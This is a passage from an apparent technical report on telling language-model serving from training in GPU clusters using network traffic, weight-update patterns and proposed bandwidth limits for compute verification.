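The observer should also expect to see both methods. For a model with 30 billion weights, LMSYS found that direct transfers took 4.2 seconds and the broadcast took 2.5. The documentation of *checkpoint engine*, Moonshot AI's software for updating weights, recommends broadcasting when many replicas need new weights at once. According to the Mooncake project, Moonshot AI used this software in the production training of Kimi K2, where an update across thousands of GPUs took about 20 seconds.

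### Why repeated weight delivery points to training

Reinforcement learning can pass the one-way transfer test because trainers send terabytes of updated weights to generators, which send back only megabytes of text. An observer might therefore mistake the trainers for prefill servers and the generators for decode servers.

The size and timing of transfers distinguish weight updates from KV caches. A weight update is the same size every time, and in a synchronous run it reaches all the replicas within seconds.

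A public service also distributes weights, but it seldom needs to replace all of them. Its developer might release a new version every few weeks, whereas a reinforcement learning run produces one after every training step. If every replica receives a complete set of weights every few minutes, some other group of machines is probably training the model, possibly in another data centre that the observer can't see. In that case, a terabyte of weights would arrive through the edge router for each update, and the site could then copy them internally.

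If the observer can also record the senders' traffic, gradient synchronisation among them just before each delivery would confirm that they are training. Further evidence would be that all the generator replicas pause at the same time. In the procedure LMSYS describes, the software pauses the generators, sends the new weights, does any final processing and then resumes generation, so the all-reduces and all-to-alls inside every replica would stop for several seconds. A public service has good reason to update only a few replicas at a time, so that its users don't have to wait.

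The bursts can be short. In the method of Hao and colleagues, the trainers' eight pipeline stages send their weights one after another, because receiving them all at once could overfill the generators' memory. Each training GPU therefore sends its 31 GB in about one second, at more than half the speed of a 400 Gb/s port, and sends nothing for the rest of the update. Averaged over a minute, its traffic would be only about 4 Gb/s.

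Some runs send much smaller updates. LoRA, for example, trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged, so the trainers need to send only the added weights. An observer looking for transfers the size of the whole model would miss these updates.

Other runs use the same GPUs for generation and training. New weights may then move only within each server, where the network switches can't record the transfer. But the servers still have to synchronise gradients, and an observer can look for that traffic between periods of generation.

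### Updates in asynchronous runs

In a synchronous run, the trainers wait for rollouts and the generators wait for new weights. An asynchronous run avoids most of this waiting because the generators keep producing rollouts with slightly outdated weights while the trainers learn from earlier ones, so the generators' traffic can be as continuous as that of a busy public service.

The training GPUs still have to send new weights to the GPUs that generate text. A developer's post excerpted on the site Feedbagel describes doing this after each training step. For Kimi K2, the transfer from 256 training GPUs to 128 generating GPUs took 1.3 seconds.

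In an asynchronous run, replicas can also receive updates at different times. Even when the trainers update all available replicas together, an unavailable replica misses the update. Hao and colleagues tested this with a 32-billion-weight model on four generating replicas. They shut down a replica at step 20 and again at step 40 while the trainers continued to update the others. The missing replica received current weights at the first update after it returned.

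An observer should therefore count how many complete copies each replica receives over several hours, rather than require every machine to take part in every delivery. A replica that receives dozens is probably generating rollouts, even if other replicas update at different times.

### Offline batch inference

In offline batch inference, a model processes a large collection of prompts when nobody is waiting for the answers. Companies use it to test models, summarise documents and generate synthetic data (text for training other models). *BlendServe* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes it as increasingly popular because it costs less than answering requests immediately.

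Offline inference can take up as much of a cluster as training does. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Heterogeneity at Hyperscale*, analysed six months of records from a cluster of 155,410 GPUs that 81 Alibaba departments share. Offline inference made up 21.6% of the workload, compared with 19.5% for training, and 98% of that inference ran generative models. The records leave out the initial training of Alibaba's largest models, which typically runs on separate clusters, so they understate training's share of the company's computing.

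A batch job has all its prompts from the start, so its software can keep the accelerators fully loaded by starting a new prompt whenever an earlier one finishes. *ServeCast* (Incerto, Yang and colleagues, 2026) represents serving as a closed workload, in which a fixed number of clients each wait for an answer before sending another request. A batch job is close to a closed workload in which the clients never pause. The cluster's speed determines when requests start, so the back-end traffic can stay steady day and night.

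Very little of this activity is visible at the edge router. If 1,000 GPUs each generate 1,850 tokens per second, the rate DeepSeek reported for decode, their output totals only 74 megabits per second as plain text. Synthetic data may never leave the building, because the operator can train another model on it there.

An observer could mistake offline inference for training, because the coupling test finds no relationship with outside requests and the load has no daily cycle. Li and colleagues found that on the Alibaba cluster, the GPUs running offline inference were much less busy at weekends, while those running training stayed busy around the clock. A weekly cycle might therefore suggest offline inference, but a job that runs for only a few days would not show one.

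Decode messages may also be larger than expected. *BatchGen* (2026) moves KV caches into the servers' main memory to make room for larger batches. For DeepSeek-R1, this allowed batches of more than 1,800 sequences, while other systems could hold only 8 to 16. If 1,800 sequences shared a decode step of Llama 3.1 70B, each all-reduce would contain about 29 MB, not far below the 39 MB for prefilling a 2,363-token prompt. The observer could then no longer recognize decode by its small messages, which are one of its clearest signs.

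The lack of communication between replicas is a more reliable sign. Several hours of flow records with no large exchanges between them would be strong evidence against a training run spread across the replicas. If the replicas also receive no new weights during that time, they are probably not generating rollouts for a training run elsewhere.

High network use is weaker evidence of training than results from the Alibaba cluster might suggest. Li and colleagues found that servers running only training jobs had the highest network traffic there, but many of the other servers ran small models that needed few connections between machines.

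Some operators run offline jobs on the same accelerators that answer users. *Valve* (Liu, Liu et al., 2026) and *OOCO* (Wu, Tang et al., 2025) propose ways to do this without making users wait too long. When user requests fall, offline work fills the spare capacity. Back-end traffic could then stay almost level while user traffic rises and falls, so the coupling test could fail even though the whole cluster is serving. The observer would again have to check whether the replicas exchange gradients.

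### Loading weights onto new replicas

A service that adds replicas to meet demand has to load the model onto each one. DeepSeek-R1 is about 642 GB in 8-bit precision, so loading ten new replicas transfers about 6.4 TB. This is close to the 8 TB of a Kimi K2 update, and an observer who sees only one burst could mistake it for reinforcement learning.

A new replica's weights may come from storage or from a running replica. LMSYS (2025) describes a version of the second method, in which a running "seed" replica sends its weights using either NCCL, the library that training runs often use for gradient exchanges, or Mooncake's transfer software. NCCL starts quickly but takes up some of the seed GPUs' computing time. Mooncake's software may need several seconds to prepare the memory, but it doesn't take computing time from the seed's GPUs while they serve. For the same reason, *checkpoint engine*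 uses direct transfers when a new replica joins a service that is already answering requests.

When a new replica receives its weights from a seed through NCCL, the transfer can look like part of a training run to an observer who identifies only the library. It differs from training traffic because the weights flow only from the seed to the new replica.

Each machine's activity before and after the transfer also helps distinguish a new serving replica from reinforcement learning. A new replica is idle until its weights arrive and then starts answering requests, while existing replicas continue without interruption. In reinforcement learning, the receiving machines were already generating text, and they resume with new weights.

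Scaling should follow demand, so a group of replicas might start each morning. If the service often adds and removes replicas, a server might receive weights several times a day, but it would stop answering requests before each load. Crashes can also cause repeated loading, usually on one replica at a time. When a company releases a new model version, the whole fleet needs new weights, which could look exactly like a single update in reinforcement learning. To tell the two apart, an observer would have to wait to see whether another update of the same size follows within hours.

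### Clusters that change role

An operator can also use the same servers for serving and training at different times. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 / R1 Reasoning System Overview*, DeepSeek moves some of its servers from serving to research and training at night.

The gap between the service's peak of 278 servers and its average of 226.75 amounts to 9,840 GPU-hours over the day. DeepSeek-V3's training took 180,000 GPU-hours per trillion tokens. At that rate, the spare capacity could train a similar model on about 55 billion tokens a day, or roughly 10 trillion in six months. This is an upper estimate, because some of the servers did other research and moving work between servers takes time. But it suggests that an inspector can't ignore night-time training.

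Servers that stop answering users at night may still be running inference. On the Alibaba cluster, departments can temporarily release GPUs reserved for important work. Li and colleagues found that the released capacity surged around midnight, to as much as 10,000 GPU-hours, and that lower-priority jobs used about 90% of it on average. Based on the shares they report, offline inference makes up well over 90% of the cluster's lower-priority work, and training about 5%.

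Traffic during the switch between jobs can help an observer identify what the servers ran overnight. When a department at Alibaba wants its GPUs back, the job using them has up to 60 seconds to shut down, and takes 13 seconds on average. A training job could use this time to save a checkpoint, so the observer might see a burst of data going to storage, then a different model loading and user requests returning. The next evening, the training job would load its checkpoint and resume gradient synchronisation.

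An observer who records only during working hours would miss this training. If the observer combines a full day of flow records, exchanges during training at night can make replicas that worked independently during the day appear connected. The observer should analyse each hour separately and compare the groups of machines that communicate from one hour to the next.

The recorder also has to be low enough in the network to capture the training traffic. At Alibaba, each access switch connects 256 to 512 GPUs, and users often ask for all of a job's GPUs to be under one switch, where all-reduces run 27% faster. A night-time training job that fits under one access switch could exchange all its gradients through that switch, and a recorder higher in the network would capture none of them.

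The table lists the misleading sign for each workload and the measurement that would best identify it.

| Workload | Misleading sign | Further measurement |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning with separate generators | Generators have the same internal traffic as a serving fleet, and weights travel in one direction | Number of complete weight updates each replica receives over several hours, and gradient exchanges among the senders |
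| Reinforcement learning on shared GPUs | Long periods of ordinary prefill and decode | Gradient exchanges between those periods |
| Offline batch inference and synthetic data generation | Steady load, no outside users and no daily cycle | Several hours of flow records, to check for exchanges that connect the replicas and for new weights |
| Offline work mixed with user requests | Back-end traffic does not follow user requests | Flow records for the same machines, to check for gradient exchanges |
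| Model loading and autoscaling | Terabytes of weights arrive in one burst | Each replica's activity before and after the transfer, and the number of transfers over at least a day |
| Clusters that change role | Only serving is visible by day, or a full day's records mix serving with training | Separate analysis of each hour, including nights and weekends, with records from the access switches |

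## Judging an unknown cluster step by step

Any single test from the previous sections can give the wrong answer. A worldwide service may have no daily cycle, a busy prefill server can send messages as regular as those of a training run, and the generators in reinforcement learning have the same internal traffic as a serving fleet. An observer should therefore combine the tests, and the order matters.

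The observer first maps which machines communicate, because the other tests work only on one job at a time. The next step is to look for gradient synchronisation, which every training run with more than one copy of a model needs and serving does not. A clear result can settle the question within minutes. If the observer finds no synchronisation, one-way flows and traffic that varies with incoming requests can show that the cluster is serving. Message sizes and timing are weaker evidence and need more detailed recordings. The observer checks weight deliveries last because counting them takes hours, but they can overturn a conclusion that the cluster is only serving users. The observer can record all the traffic at once and analyse it in this order.

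| Test | What serving shows | What training shows | What makes the test fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Map the machines that exchange back-end traffic | Many separate groups, from one server to a few dozen | One group that contains the whole run | Cache transfers join replicas into one group, or a training run fits inside one scale-up domain |
| 2. Look for regular exchange between groups that each hold a whole model | None | Equal amounts at equal intervals | The run has only one copy of the model, or synchronises less often than the recording can show |
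| 3. Check for large one-way flows between groups | Flows of varying size from prefill to decode | Only flows to and from storage | Prefill and decode share servers, servers change roles, or the flows are weight updates |
| 4. Compare back-end traffic with requests | Traffic follows requests within seconds | No relationship | Requests start inside the building, the service is fully loaded, or replicas do not use the back-end network |
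| 5. Measure variation in message size and timing | Changes from one forward pass to the next | The same pattern in every step | Full prefill servers and batch jobs are regular, while experts make training less regular |
| 6. Count complete weight deliveries | A few, at start-up or when a new version comes out | In reinforcement learning, one after every update | Only small added weights travel, or the same GPUs generate and train |

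### Mapping the groups

The observer takes flow records from the back-end switches, leaves out storage and management servers, and links any two machines that exchange data. Jiang and colleagues used this method on one minute of records from a cluster of 2,880 GPUs. They identified 19 training jobs and checked the result with the teams that ran them.

For a cluster that might be serving, the observer should draw the map twice. The first map covers the whole recording. The second covers windows of a second or less and uses the rule from the one-way transfer test, which groups two machines only if large flows lead from each to the other, directly or through other machines. Accelerators that share a forward pass exchange data almost constantly, so they usually stay together in the short windows. Cache transfers don't link machines under this rule because they go one way, and gradient exchanges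 don't appear in windows that fall between them. This leaves tightly linked groups, each of which may hold a whole copy of the model. The first map then shows which of these groups are in contact.

Pipeline serving is an exception. Its activations travel only forward, so the short windows split a replica into its stages. The observer can recognise this from one-way flows that always pass through the same machines in the same order.

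A single measurement for the whole building can't separate jobs like this. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) models a power meter that serves one large training run and several smaller ones. The smaller runs' power draw fluctuates in the same frequency range as the large run's, which adds false signals where an inspector would look for the real one.

The size of a group also limits how much training it could do. At 400 trillion operations per second each, 1,000 GPUs would need about 290 days to perform 10<sup>25</sup> operations. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than that poses systemic risk (Ansari, 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*). Small groups may therefore matter less to a regulator, but only if they are separate. Scher and Thiergart, in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, consider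 size alone a poor sign, because a government that controls all the work in a data centre could divide a large run into jobs that look small.

### Looking for regular exchange between copies

The observer lists the times at which large amounts of data pass between the tightly linked groups, and calculates how much the intervals vary:

*c* = standard deviation of the intervals ÷ average interval

The value is 0 for perfectly regular exchanges and about 1 for exchanges that start at random moments. It should be close to 0 for training and near 1 or higher for cache transfers between serving groups.

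Researchers who schedule training jobs have relied on this regularity for years. *CASSINI* (2023) plots traffic from three consecutive training steps of a small GPT model copied across four servers, and covers a larger model that combines data, pipeline and tensor parallelism on eight servers. Jiang and colleagues use the burst of traffic between model copies to mark the end of each step.

Regular timing alone doesn't show that a cluster is training, since an operator might also move caches or weights on a schedule. In a gradient exchange, every group sends about as much as it receives, and the amount stays the same each time. In a ring all-reduce, each accelerator sends nearly twice the size of the gradients it holds.

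The recording should cover at least ten intervals between exchanges. This takes a little over three minutes if the copies exchange data at every 20-second step, and about five and a half hours if they train separately for 100 steps between exchanges. A shorter recording could fall entirely between two exchanges and make a training run look like a set of independent replicas.

The test is harder when a training system stores only a slice of the weights on each accelerator. The accelerators then fetch weights from each other throughout the step, so the whole run appears as one group in the short windows instead of several copies. The observer has to look for a repeating pattern in that group's traffic, such as a longer gap once per step.

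The start of a training run can provide another clue. Scher and Thiergart point out that thousands of chips may go from idle to busy at once, which would appear in network traffic as well as power use. While training Llama 3.1 405B, Meta saw the data centre's power consumption change almost instantly by tens of megawatts.

### Checking for one-way flows

Once the groups are known, the observer applies the one-way transfer test by adding up the traffic in each direction between each pair of groups. If there are large one-way flows, the observer checks whether their sizes vary, as with KV caches, or stay the same, as with weight transfers. A cluster without large one-way flows could still be serving.

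Scher and Thiergart suggest enforcing one-way traffic instead of only observing it. An operator would declare which chips hold a model's early layers and which hold its later layers, and the network would carry data only from the first set to the second, so gradients could not return. They expect this to need custom networking equipment and are unsure how easily an operator could get around it.

### Comparing traffic with requests

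The observer next runs the coupling test separately for each group. A clear peak at a delay of a few seconds is good evidence that outside requests drive the group's work, but the absence of a peak is only weak evidence of training.

When each replica fits inside a single server, there may be no back-end traffic to compare. An observer who can measure each server's power use could compare that instead. *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026) describes inference load as closely tied to user activity, with daily and weekly patterns, and training as running at or near full rated power for days to months. These patterns apply to whole sites over hours, so the observer would need to check that they also hold for one server over seconds.

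### Measuring variation

To compare two periods, the observer makes a table for each one of how many bytes every server sent to every other server. If *a<sub>ij</sub>* and *b<sub>ij</sub>* are the amounts that server *i* sent to server *j* in the two periods, their difference is:

*d* = Σ |*a<sub>ij</sub>* − *b<sub>ij</sub>*| ÷ Σ (*a<sub>ij</sub>* + *b<sub>ij</sub>*)

A value of 0 means the two tables are identical, and 1 means that no pair of servers communicated in both periods.

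The difference between successive steps of a training run should be very small. *TopoOpt* (2022) studied hundreds of training jobs at Meta, most of which ran for more than 10 hours, and found that the table stayed the same from step to step for the whole run. The table changed within a step, as the job moved from the forward pass to the backward pass and then the all-reduce, so the observer should compare whole steps rather than arbitrary slices of time.

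In training, flows also overlap in the same patterns again and again. *Supercharging Packet-level Network Simulation of Large Model Training via Memoization and Fast-Forwarding* (2026) analysed a recording from 256 A100s training a model with 18 billion weights. The recording contained 65,870 cases of overlapping flows but only 1,488 distinct patterns, so each pattern occurred about 44 times on average.

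A mixture-of-experts model's traffic would be less regular. A serving cluster has no training steps, so the observer has to compare time windows of equal length instead. The windows should be short, because averaging over thousands of forward passes can make a busy service look almost as steady as training.

Message sizes add detail to byte totals. If the operator cooperates, software on the servers could record them. Baydamirli and Unat's tool logs individual RDMA operations, including those that GPUs start without involving the CPU. It slowed all-reduces by 1.3% on 128 GPUs and by less than 2% on 1,024. An inspector who doesn't trust the operator's software would need packet headers from an optical tap instead.

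### Counting weight deliveries

Finally, the observer adds up the bulk data that arrives at each replica and counts how often the total matches a full copy of the model. A generator in a reinforcement learning run that updates its weights every five minutes would receive 72 copies in six hours, while a replica in a public service might receive one or none. Without this count, the observer could mistake the generators for decode servers.

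### Combining the results

If the groups exchange equal amounts of data at regular intervals, and the amounts are large enough to be gradients, the cluster is almost certainly training. The other tests then add little, because some of the traffic in a training run can also follow requests.

If several hours of records contain no such exchange, the observer can rule out an ordinary training run that spans the groups. Flows that vary with prompts, or traffic that follows requests, then point to a service with users. Steady work with neither pattern is more likely to be offline batch inference. But if the replicas repeatedly receive weights, they are probably generating text for a training run, even if the trainers are in another building.

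The observer should reach a separate conclusion for each group and for different times of day. For some groups, the observer should conclude that the traffic isn't enough to tell serving from training.

### Three invented clusters

The following clusters are hypothetical. Every server has eight GPUs and eight 400 Gb/s back-end ports. Some of the numbers are calculated, and the values for coupling and variation are assumptions about what an observer might find.

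The first cluster has 512 GPUs in 64 servers. Each server runs one replica of a dense model (one without experts) with 70 billion weights. The second has 544 GPUs and serves a model like DeepSeek-V3, with eight prefill groups of 32 GPUs and two decode groups of 144. The third has 1,024 GPUs and trains a dense model of the same size as the first cluster's. It holds 32 copies of the model, each split across four servers, with tensor parallelism within each server and pipeline parallelism between servers.

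| Test | Dense replicas | Expert-parallel service | Training run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups in short windows | 64 groups of one server | 8 groups of 4 servers and 2 groups of 18 | 32 groups of 4 servers |
| Groups over one hour | 64 groups of one server | One group of 68 servers | One group of 128 servers |
| Regular exchange between groups | None in six hours | None in six hours | 17 GB per port every 4.4 seconds |
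| One-way flows | None | About 740 Gb/s from prefill to decode | Only to and from storage |
| Highest correlation with requests | 0.6, using server power | 0.5 | 0.01 |
| Difference between successive periods | No back-end traffic to compare | 15% | 1% |
| Complete weight deliveries per replica in a day | One | None | None |
| Conclusion | Probably serving | Serving | Training |

In the cluster of dense replicas, the back-end network is nearly silent. Suppose each port averages one megabit per second, mostly from monitoring software. In six hours, it carries 2.7 GB. To synchronise the gradients of the whole model across 64 servers, each GPU would have to send:

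70 billion weights ÷ 8 GPUs × 4 bytes × 2 × 63/64 ≈ 69 GB

The port therefore carried only about 4% of the data in one full gradient exchange. Unless the operator compressed the gradients at least 25-fold or sent them over another network, these servers were not training the model together.

Training on a small set of added weights is harder to rule out. With 200 million added weights, each exchange would need about 0.2 GB per port, so 13 exchanges would fit into the 2.7 GB. That is very few for ordinary fine-tuning, but it could be enough if each server trained on its own for long periods between exchanges. A single server could also train a model with no back-end traffic. The link between requests and each server's power use makes this less likely but still possible, so the conclusion is only "probably serving".

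The expert-parallel service is the easiest of the three to misjudge. The map for the whole hour shows a single group of 68 servers, which is how a large training job would also appear. Each GPU sends more than 100 Gb/s, and hundreds of them exchange data at the same time. An observer who saw only this evidence would probably conclude that the cluster was being used for training.

The short windows separate the ten groups. If each prefill GPU processes 4,000 tokens per second and each token has 90 kB of cache, the flow from prefill to decode is:

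256 GPUs × 4,000 tokens × 90 kB ≈ 92 GB/s, or about 740 Gb/s

The cache traffic is only about 1% as large as the traffic between experts. With 4,000-token prompts, it is 256 caches per second of about 360 MB each. The two decode groups never exchange data with each other. Each group rearranges its experts every 10 minutes, which moves up to 82 GB of weights, an eighth of a full copy of the model, within the group. An observer who counted every transfer of weights as a delivery would mistake this for reinforcement learning.

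For the training run, the observer can predict the length of a step. Training takes about six operations per weight for each token, two in the forward pass and four in the backward pass. With four million tokens per step and 400 trillion operations per second on each GPU:

- calculation: 6 × 70 billion × 4 million ÷ (1,024 × 400 trillion) ≈ 4.1 seconds
- gradients sent by each GPU: 70 billion ÷ 32 × 4 bytes × 2 × 31/32 ≈ 17 GB
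- time to send them at 50 GB/s: about 0.34 seconds

One minute of flow records would contain about 13 exchanges, enough to identify the run. If the copies exchanged gradients only once every 100 steps, the observer would need more than an hour to see ten exchanges.

The pipeline traffic in this example is much smaller. Each port between two stages carries about 0.26 GB of activations forward and the same amount of gradients back per step. If the observer counts only very large flows, they will miss the pipelines in the short windows and see 128 separate servers. The regular exchange will still be obvious, but the observer won't know how many copies of the model there are.

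### Proposals for classifying workloads

Heim and colleagues judged that cloud providers could probably recognise large training and inference jobs. In six interviews, commercial providers said they often already collect the kind of data this requires, including data on network use, to improve their services.

The proposed process starts well before anyone examines traffic. A provider first lists the hardware it offers that could train the most advanced models. It then records known workloads on that hardware and uses the recordings to set thresholds or train a classifier. When a customer asks for such hardware, the provider checks the customer's identity, asks what the hardware is for, and compares the answer with the classifier's result. If that result is inconclusive, people investigate. The six tests would fit into that comparison.

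Heim and colleagues also warn that even a 5% error rate may be too high when the provider has to report suspected training to a regulator. Suppose a provider hosts 1,000 large jobs, of which 20 are training runs, and its classifier mislabels 5% of each kind. It would flag 19 training runs and 49 other jobs, so 72% of its reports would be wrong. The provider could make fewer false reports by asking customers for an explanation first.

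Scher and Thiergart compare several possible signs of training. They rate bandwidth between servers as highly feasible to use in less than a year, but add that advances in distributed training may make it less useful. They give bandwidth within servers only a medium rating and doubt that it can separate training from serving. These ratings are expert judgements, not test results, but they are consistent with the traffic calculations.

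One proposal is to set thresholds for each site using recordings made there. Inspectors would get temporary access to the code while the operator ran its usual approved workloads, and would record the network traffic and power use. If later recordings differed, the inspectors could look at the code again. This avoids relying on a classifier trained on someone else's models and hardware, though it is unclear how long the recordings would remain representative. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) tests detectors based on this idea, as well as ordinary classifiers, using the electric current that a GPU draws.

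Ansari rates workload classification as ready to use where operators cooperate, but notes that it becomes less accurate when training is spread across several providers. Each provider would then see only part of the traffic. A determined operator could also alter some of the signs the procedure relies on.

### How accurate are existing classifiers?

The best results come from measurements on the GPUs. Rahman and Tajdari identified training with 98.2% accuracy on nine GPU models, using once-per-second readings from the chips, such as power, temperature and memory use. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) used only the power draw of a single H200 to separate training, inference and other computing with 97% accuracy, including on models absent from the classifier's training data.

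No one appears to have published a classifier that uses network data alone to tell whether a language model cluster is serving or training. No one seems to have tested the six steps together on clusters whose use the observer did not know, either. Jiang and colleagues come closest in scale, with five jobs of 1,024 GPUs each, but all five were training jobs.

*Fingerprinting AI Applications and Phases in Edge-Assisted Distributed Learning and Inference*, by Oyaniyi, Mallik and colleagues, describes a test on a much smaller scale, with three small Nvidia Jetson computers on a local network. A classifier using only network data separated learning from inference with 100% accuracy. In the learning tasks, two of the computers trained a model on their own data and sent their updates to the third, which combined them. A second classifier recognised the phases of learning, such as sending a model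 out or returning an update, with 95.9% accuracy.

The perfect score is hard to apply to a data centre. The models were small ones for recognising images and human movement, with none of the tensor, pipeline or expert traffic of a large language model. Oyaniyi and colleagues also used an object detector for inference and two other networks for learning, so the classifier may have learned to recognise the applications instead of the difference between learning and inference.

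## Bandwidth limits meant to permit serving and prevent training

Traffic is harder to classify when an operator tries to disguise it, so inspectors could instead limit how much data groups of chips can exchange, allowing enough for users' text but too little for gradients. Scher and Thiergart work out such a limit in an appendix to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. Their numbers are illustrative, and they say that real limits would need input from AI developers.

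The proposal would divide a data centre into pods of about 128 chips. Chips would keep their usual fast links within a pod, but special network equipment would limit traffic between pods to 1 Mb/s in each direction. Inspectors would check this equipment with random visits and security cameras, without needing to see the operator's weights, code or data. They would also have to rule out hidden radio links, because a 5G phone can reach about 500 Mb/s, which could be enough for a pod to join a distributed training run. Enclosing each pod in a metal cage that blocks radio signals might prevent this.

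Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* makes a related proposal, to cap the data leaving inference servers so that an attacker who controls them can't steal the model. Preventing theft and preventing training need different limits. If gradients took 10 hours to cross a link, few developers would train over it, but a thief would be willing to wait 10 hours for a copy of the weights.

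### How the limit follows from Llama 3.1 405B

Meta used groups of 128 H100s for most of the training of Llama 3.1 405B, and each group held one copy of the model. Scher and Thiergart treat such a group as a pod. They assume that after each training step, every pod sends its gradients to a central server and receives the average:

- gradients: 406 billion weights × 2 bytes ≈ 812 GB per step
- bandwidth: 812 GB ÷ 6.2 seconds per step ≈ 131 GB/s in each direction

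A ring all-reduce would send nearly twice as much, so this is a low estimate for ordinary training.

Serving only has to move tokens. Llama's vocabulary has about 128,000 entries, so 17 bits are enough to identify any token (2<sup>17</sup> = 131,072). Meta reported about 5,000 prompt tokens per second on 16 GPUs, which would be 40,000 for a pod of 128:

- 40,000 tokens × 17 bits ÷ 8 = 85 KB/s

Output needs only about 17 KB/s, because decode is slower. Gradients therefore take up about 1.5 million times as much bandwidth as prompts.

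A developer trying to evade the limit would use a training method that sends less data between pods. With one such method, DiLoCo, each pod trains its own copy of the model for many steps before the pods combine their accumulated changes. Scher and Thiergart cite one experiment in which a model with 150 million weights did about as well as with ordinary training when its copies synchronised only every 500 steps. In another, a model with 1.1 billion weights did slightly worse when its copies synchronised every 125 steps. A separate method compressed gradients 117-fold during fine-tuning without hurting the result.

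Based on these experiments, Scher and Thiergart assume that a developer could send 100 times less data, 100 times less often. Each pod would then exchange 8.12 GB every 620 seconds, or 13.1 MB/s in each direction. They chose a limit of 1 Mb/s (125 KB/s) to make training roughly 100 times slower. At that rate, one exchange would take about 18 hours instead of 10 minutes.

The 10,000-fold reduction is a rough guess, since nobody has shown that the two savings multiply for a model of this size. However, developers have had little reason to test this, because communication may take up only a tenth of the training time in an ordinary cluster, and reducing it further saves little. Behind a slow link, it takes up more than 99% of the time, so halving the data nearly halves the length of the run. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale* concludes that training over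 slow connections is technically feasible for the largest models, but that decentralised developers are unlikely to gather enough computing power this decade. An operator with thousands of GPUs already in pods would not have that problem.

The limit restricts pipeline training more severely. Suppose each pod holds a few layers of a very large model and passes activations to the next pod. Even with a narrow hidden size of 5,000, each token's activations take up 10,000 bytes, so the link carries 12.5 tokens per second. Compressing the activations 100-fold would raise this to 1,250 tokens per second, about 1/2,000 of the rate in Llama's training run.

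### Loading a model through a slow link

Loading Llama 3.1 405B into a pod at 1 Mb/s would take about 75 days. Scher and Thiergart therefore add a physical switch that occasionally restores full bandwidth, for example once every 48 hours.

This exception could also help someone training a model. In 48 hours, the slow link carries 21.6 GB in each direction, while a window long enough to load the model lets through at least 812 GB. If the window is open both ways, the pods could use it to exchange a complete, uncompressed update. By then they would have trained separately for about 28,000 of Llama's steps, far more than the 500 in the DiLoCo experiment, so the result would probably be poor. Inspectors could remove most of the risk by opening the window only for incoming data and checking what comes in. *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* (Sarbakysh and Moskvin, 2026) suggests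 first placing the weights on a server that the inspectors trust, where they can confirm that the model is approved.

### Serving at DeepSeek's rates

The limit leaves little room for faster serving, because Llama's prompts already need 0.68 Mb/s. DeepSeek's throughput figures from February 2025 are much higher. Sixteen of its eight-GPU servers would make a pod of 128 GPUs:

- output: 16 × 14,800 tokens per second × 17 bits ≈ 4 Mb/s
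- output with 200 bytes of wrapping per token: 16 × 14,800 × 200 × 8 bits ≈ 380 Mb/s
- input: 16 × 73,700 tokens per second × 17 bits ≈ 20 Mb/s

The input and output figures describe pods that do only prefill or only decode.

The models and hardware differ, so these numbers don't show that Scher and Thiergart made a mistake. Llama uses all of its 405 billion weights for every token, while DeepSeek-V3 uses 37 billion. DeepSeek also ran H800s in large groups, whereas the Llama figures come from 16 H100s, and DeepSeek's input rate includes cached tokens. Scher and Thiergart warned that throughput per GPU probably changes with the size of the pod, and called this a major source of error.

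A separate estimate gives a similar result. Sarbakysh and Moskvin assume that DeepSeek-R1 can process up to about 10,000 tokens per second on each GPU and that each token takes two bytes. A rack of 72 GPUs would then need 1.4 MB/s, and a pod of 128 would need about 2.5 MB/s (20 Mb/s).

The table compares serving and training traffic for a pod of 128 GPUs. The cache figures are for pods that do only prefill, which the next part explains.

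| Traffic across the pod's boundary | Mb/s in the busier direction |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B, prompts | 0.68 |
| DeepSeek, output as bare tokens | 4 |
| DeepSeek, input as bare tokens | 20 |
| Llama 3.1 405B, reduced-communication training | 105 |
| DeepSeek, output with streaming wrapping | 380 |
| Ring-2.5-1T, caches for 32,000-token prompts | 41,000 |
| Qwen3.5-397B, caches for 32,000-token prompts | 132,000 |
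| MiniMax-M2.5, caches for 32,000-token prompts | 960,000 |
| Llama 3.1 405B, ordinary gradient synchronisation | 1,050,000 |

Bare tokens still need less bandwidth than reduced-communication training, but for DeepSeek's input the difference is only a factor of five. Streamed output with its wrapping needs 3.6 times more bandwidth than that kind of training, so no limit on total bandwidth could permit the output and still slow the training. Scher and Thiergart thought better training methods were unlikely to close the gap between gradients and tokens, but faster serving also narrows it by increasing the bandwidth that tokens need.

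### When prefill and decode are in different pods

The gap almost disappears if an operator puts prefill in one pod and decode in another, because every request's KV cache then has to cross the boundary. A prefill pod of 128 H200s running MiniMax-M2.5 would contain 16 of the eight-GPU replicas for which *Prefill-as-a-Service* measured 59.9 Gb/s with 32,000-token prompts:

- 16 × 59.9 Gb/s ≈ 960 Gb/s, or 120 GB/s

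This is close to the 131 GB/s of gradients that a Llama pod sends in ordinary training, and nearly a million times the proposed limit.

At the same prompt length, a pod of 128 GPUs would send between 41 and 132 Gb/s, depending on which of the four hybrid-attention models the researchers tested it was running. These models use full attention in only some layers. Ring-2.5-1T would need about 23 Gb/s for 128,000-token prompts, which is still 23,000 times the limit.

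A slow link also disrupts serving much more than training. A developer can postpone a gradient exchange for hundreds of steps, but a decode server can't start an answer until the prompt's cache arrives. For Llama 3.1 70B, a 32,000-token prompt has a cache of about 10 GB, which would take 23 hours to cross a 1 Mb/s link. The proposal therefore rules out sending caches between pods, regardless of its effect on training.

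### A prototype with four GPUs

Sarbakysh and Moskvin built a small version of the system in a project that Scher supervised. They connected two servers, each with two A100s, by 100 Gb/s Ethernet and recorded the traffic between them. The traffic averaged 2 to 3 GB/s when they trained a Llama model with 8 billion weights across both servers, and about 10 kB/s when a single server generated text.

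One proposal sets an alert threshold of 1 to 10 Mb/s and a hard cap of 1 MB/s (8 Mb/s). Its estimate of 1.4 MB/s for a 72-GPU rack exceeds the cap, so the cap would slow a large server running at full speed.

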